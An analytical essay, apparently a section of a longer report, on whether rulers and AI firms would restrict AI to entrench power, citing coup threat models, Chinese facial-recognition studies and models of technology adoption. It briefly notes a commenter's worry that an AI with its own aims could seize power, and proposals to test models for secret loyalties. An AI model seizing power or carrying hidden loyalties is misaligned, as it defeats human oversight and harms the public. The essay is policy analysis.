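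Drago and Laine's own sources show that oil states can turn out very differently. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly more than $8,000 a head from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and autocrats had ruled both since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell only from 263 to 109. Research that Drago and Laine cite attributes Oman's better record to its rulers' fear of revolt, but they argue that a government with advanced surveillance and armed drones would have no such fear. If so, the use of AI by the police and army is a greater danger than the state's reliance on rents, because a state that lives on rents may still look after people who can overthrow it.

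*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control without anybody planning it. As AI replaces human workers, officials and artists, institutions would have less reason to respond to human wishes, and each step would seem sensible at the time. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) objects that this account includes only feedback that worsens the problem. People who expect to lose their jobs or influence will organise against it, and that conflict could start before the technology arrives. American voters were already rejecting data centres in November 2026, though mostly because of bills and water. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions whether institutions respond to people well enough today for Kulveit et al.'s framework to hold.

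Neglecting people is also different from denying them AI. In Drago and Laine's argument, companies get rich by selling AI to everyone who can pay, so businesses would use it widely while many of the people it replaces would be poor. A reason to restrict access has to come from something else, such as a ruler's fear of what other people could do with AI.

Davidson and colleagues think a few company executives or officials could gain exclusive access to the most powerful AI systems and use it to seize power. They expect such people to justify restricting access on security or productivity grounds. With millions of copies of a system working on weapons, hacking or political strategy, a small group could prepare a coup without recruiting many people. Controlling a fraction of the armed forces might be enough, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions. They make no claim about how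 many leaders would attempt a coup.

A ruler who depended on AI would also face new dangers. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that the threats and appeals to loyalty autocrats use to control people don't work on AI. It concludes that autocracies will become less secure in the long run, because they will face AI they cannot discipline and growing numbers of redundant, resentful citizens. In an online discussion of Davidson and colleagues' report, *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter argues that anyone who seized power with AI would have to trust it. With few people left to check it, a system with its own aims could take power itself.

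The argument for restriction also depends on AI being profitable when only a few people can use it. A railway that only the court may use earns almost nothing, but AI in a data centre might design drugs or write software with no public access. A ruler gives up little by keeping AI narrow if it can produce most of its benefits that way, but gives up most of them if they come mainly from millions of businesses finding their own uses for it. None of these authors settles which is true, and the answer may matter more to a ruler's choice than his character does.

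### Facial recognition in China

The best evidence that AI can strengthen a ruler concerns facial recognition. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) used news reports to count 9,267 protests, demands and threats across China from 2014 to 2020. Among nearly 3 million government contracts, they found 28,023 in which police and other public security agencies bought from facial-recognition companies.

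Local police bought more of the technology after unrest. When a district's unrest was one standard deviation higher, purchases the next quarter were about 0.2 standard deviations higher. Richer or faster-growing places might have had more of both, so Beraja and colleagues also looked at unrest caused by the weather, which affects whether people go out to protest. The effect on purchases was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

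They used the weather again to test whether the purchases worked. Where police had bought one standard deviation more facial recognition, weather that favours protest increased unrest by about a quarter less. Where police had also bought more high-resolution cameras, it increased unrest by about half as much. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no significant difference, which suggests that the result does not merely reflect well-run local government. The estimate of a quarter is rather imprecise, and in the simplest version of the test it is significant only at the 10% level. The police also chose where to buy, so other differences between places could account for part of the effect.

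The purchases did not hold back innovation. Companies that won a first contract after local unrest produced about ten more software products within two years, a 49% increase that included products for commercial customers. They also became about three times as likely to start exporting. Police departments hired fewer officers in the year after buying the technology, and more of the new recruits worked at desks. This is a small example of a government needing fewer people to keep control. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

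*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a conference paper from August 2026, tested the effect with different data. It identified cameras in 8.2 million street photographs and linked them to about 136,000 protests. Cities that had bought facial recognition had fewer protests, especially where cameras were dense. Cameras alone discouraged protest only within about 200 metres and had no reliable effect on a city's total. Beraja and colleagues also found that cameras alone did not reduce unrest. The new findings are correlations, so they cannot rule out that calmer cities bought more facial recognition.

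Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, point out that recorded protests in China have kept rising despite the surveillance. They accept that there might have been even more protests without it, so the rise does not contradict the statistical studies. But it shows that surveillance has not removed the reasons to protest, such as unpaid wages and seized land. They think AI helps governments that are becoming autocratic more than established autocracies, because a new autocrat can buy ready-made surveillance systems.

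These studies examine a police tool and do not test whether a government gains by keeping AI from its citizens. China has bought facial recognition on a vast scale, and hundreds of millions of its people also use chatbots.

### What the models predict

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, γ measures how much of a ruler's incumbency advantage a technology destroys, and they assume it is at least 1. If AI makes a ruler harder to remove, γ falls below 1. The following calculation is an illustration outside their assumptions.

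Suppose AI raises output by a fifth (α = 1.2), the ruler's advantage with AI is μ = 0.25, and his advantage without it would be half as large (γ = 0.5). Adopting is worth 1.2 × 0.75 = 0.9 to him and refusing is worth ½ + 0.125 − 0.2 = 0.425, so he adopts. Any ruler with a positive μ would do the same when γ is 1 or less, because refusing would make him both poorer and easier to remove. With the same α and μ, he would refuse only if γ were above 2.4, which means that AI would destroy more than 58% of his advantage.

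A ruler may want AI for himself but not for his subjects. The model leaves out this choice but can be extended to cover it. Suppose the ruler reserves AI for his police and army, which raises his revenue by only 5%. His subjects would still like a successor who shared it, so they remove him whenever the cost of doing so is below 0.2, the value of the technology to them. He prefers this to wide use only if exclusive control of AI raises his advantage above 0.56, compared with 0.25 when everyone has it. If he could collect the full 20% gain without sharing AI, he would still need an advantage of more than 0.45. Reserving AI is therefore worthwhile only if it makes him much safer, because people resent being shut out.

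That conclusion assumes that the public wants AI. Citizens who expected it to take their jobs might welcome a ruler's restrictions on it, and he could then impose them without losing political support.

In Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin's legitimacy model, a ruler can cap the use of a technology. The key variable, g, measures how the technology changes people's acceptance of his rule, and therefore the share of output he can collect. A ruler with g = −0.3 would allow free use of a technology that could double output. If AI could instead multiply output by ten, he would cap its use at the point where output was 3.3 times its original level, because his revenue would be 1.23, compared with 0.74 under a ban and 0.50 under free use.

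In the legitimacy model, a ruler is more likely to cap a more powerful technology, though no more likely to ban it. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, by contrast, a larger gain makes a ruler more willing to let a technology in. The models differ because the legitimacy model assumes that each further productive use loses the ruler more support, without limit. This assumption fits AI only if its most productive uses are also the most threatening. Anthropic's restricted and public models scored almost the same on a test of scientific research, which suggests that the assumption does not hold for hacking and biological weapons. It would be harder for a government to remove AI's ability to organise a campaign, because office work uses the same planning and writing skills.

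### What pushes towards wide use

A company that holds a model back can lose sales to its competitors, and open-weight models that trail the leaders by only a few months limit how long a restriction can last. Both pressures depend on several developers having models of similar capability. If one company had a two-year lead, its customers could not buy a comparable model elsewhere, so holding a model back would delay sales without losing them. Restrictions would also last longer, especially if Chinese companies followed Alibaba in keeping their best models closed.

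Automated AI research could produce such a lead. Davidson and colleagues expect that once AI surpasses human experts at improving AI, the leading project will advance much faster than its rivals. Those rivals could also automate their research, so the lead would grow only if the leader had more computers, or had better methods and could keep them secret.

Automation could also change how a company uses its computers. Suppose an hour of computing earns $1 from customers but is worth only 50 cents when spent on the company's own research. The company sells all the computing it can. If automation raised the value of that research to $1.50 an hour, the company would do better to use the computers itself. It might then stop offering its best model even if it had no wish to keep the model from others, and from outside this would look the same as a deliberate restriction.

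Rivalry between states encourages governments to adopt AI, but not always to share it. A country needs productive industry to keep up with its rivals over many years, and this favours wide use. If military strength came to depend mainly on a few research centres, a government might do better to direct chips and electricity to them. During its Self-Strengthening Movement, China was under foreign threat but confined new technology largely to weapons, a policy that served it badly. A state far ahead of its rivals would feel less pressure to adopt AI quickly in any form.

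Wide use of AI can raise tax revenue by less than it raises output, which weakens one reason for a government to favour it. Suppose a country produces 100 a year, of which 60 goes to wages, taxed at 40%, and 40 to profits, taxed at 20%. The government collects 32. If AI raises output to 120 and the whole gain goes to profits, the government collects 36, so revenue grows by 12.5% while output grows by 20%. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) models this effect for the European Union, where most countries tax labour more heavily than capital. It finds that automation worsens government deficits when it lowers labour's share of income, even though output and wages both rise in the main version of the model.

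A government could tax the use of AI instead. *Position* (2026) proposes a tax on the tokens that AI models process, introduced before governments come to depend on AI companies for revenue and lose interest in their citizens. Its comparison with oil states is careless, since it counts Oman among countries where most people live in abject poverty. But the tax would give governments a financial reason to support wide use, because they would collect more as more people used AI. That reason would weaken if a few automated companies produced most of the country's output, since the state could tax them whether or not the public had access.

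### Telling safety from control

Governments and companies can limit AI for good reasons. For example, a developer might withhold a model's ability to help a novice make a biological weapon because it would be dangerous in public hands. A ruler who wanted to protect his own position would give the same reason, so the design of a restriction is better evidence of its motive than its stated purpose.

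| What to check | If the purpose is safety | If the purpose is control |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities withheld | Those that could cause mass harm | Those that help opponents or competitors |
| Who gets an exemption | Anyone who passes a check related to the danger, including critics | Allies, and people who have done the controller a favour |
| The controller's own use | Similar rules apply, with a record of exceptions | Insiders may do anything |
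| When the limit ends | When safeguards improve or equal models are freely available | After a concession, or never |
| Who sees the evidence | Independent testers | Only the controller |

Anthropic's restrictions on hacking and biology mostly fit the middle column, because the company withholds dangerous abilities and has given more organisations access over time. Its limits on copying the model fit the last column better, although it can give a safety reason for them too. China's ban on chatbot answers that might subvert the state is openly about control.

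It is harder to tell whether the American order against Fable 5 was an attempt at control. Anthropic made promises to officials before they lifted the order. Officials may have used the order to extract concessions, or the promises may have been the improvement in testing that they wanted. Similar demands from the government when it had no security complaint would suggest that it was seeking control.

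Secrecy alone is a weak sign that those who run frontier AI are protecting their control, because publishing details of dangerous abilities could help attackers. Independent testers with security clearance could examine those details without making them public, so refusing to allow even them would be more suspicious.

How a restriction on AI changes over time may reveal more about its purpose than its first version does. Drago and Laine want governments and companies to strengthen defences against AI-enabled attacks, partly because fear of such attacks supports calls to centralise AI. If the restrictions are for safety, they should loosen as the defences improve. A controller who kept finding new reasons for the same restriction would probably have a purpose other than safety.

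A restriction can concentrate power even when the people who impose it are sincere, because an executive who withholds a dangerous model from the public still has access to it. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend giving several independent organisations access to the strongest systems, setting rules that company heads cannot override, and testing models for secret loyalties. Anthropic has shared its restricted models with well over a hundred organisations, which meets part of these recommendations. Davidson and colleagues also want companies to disclose how they use their computing power, which would show outsiders whether a company was keeping its best model for its own research.
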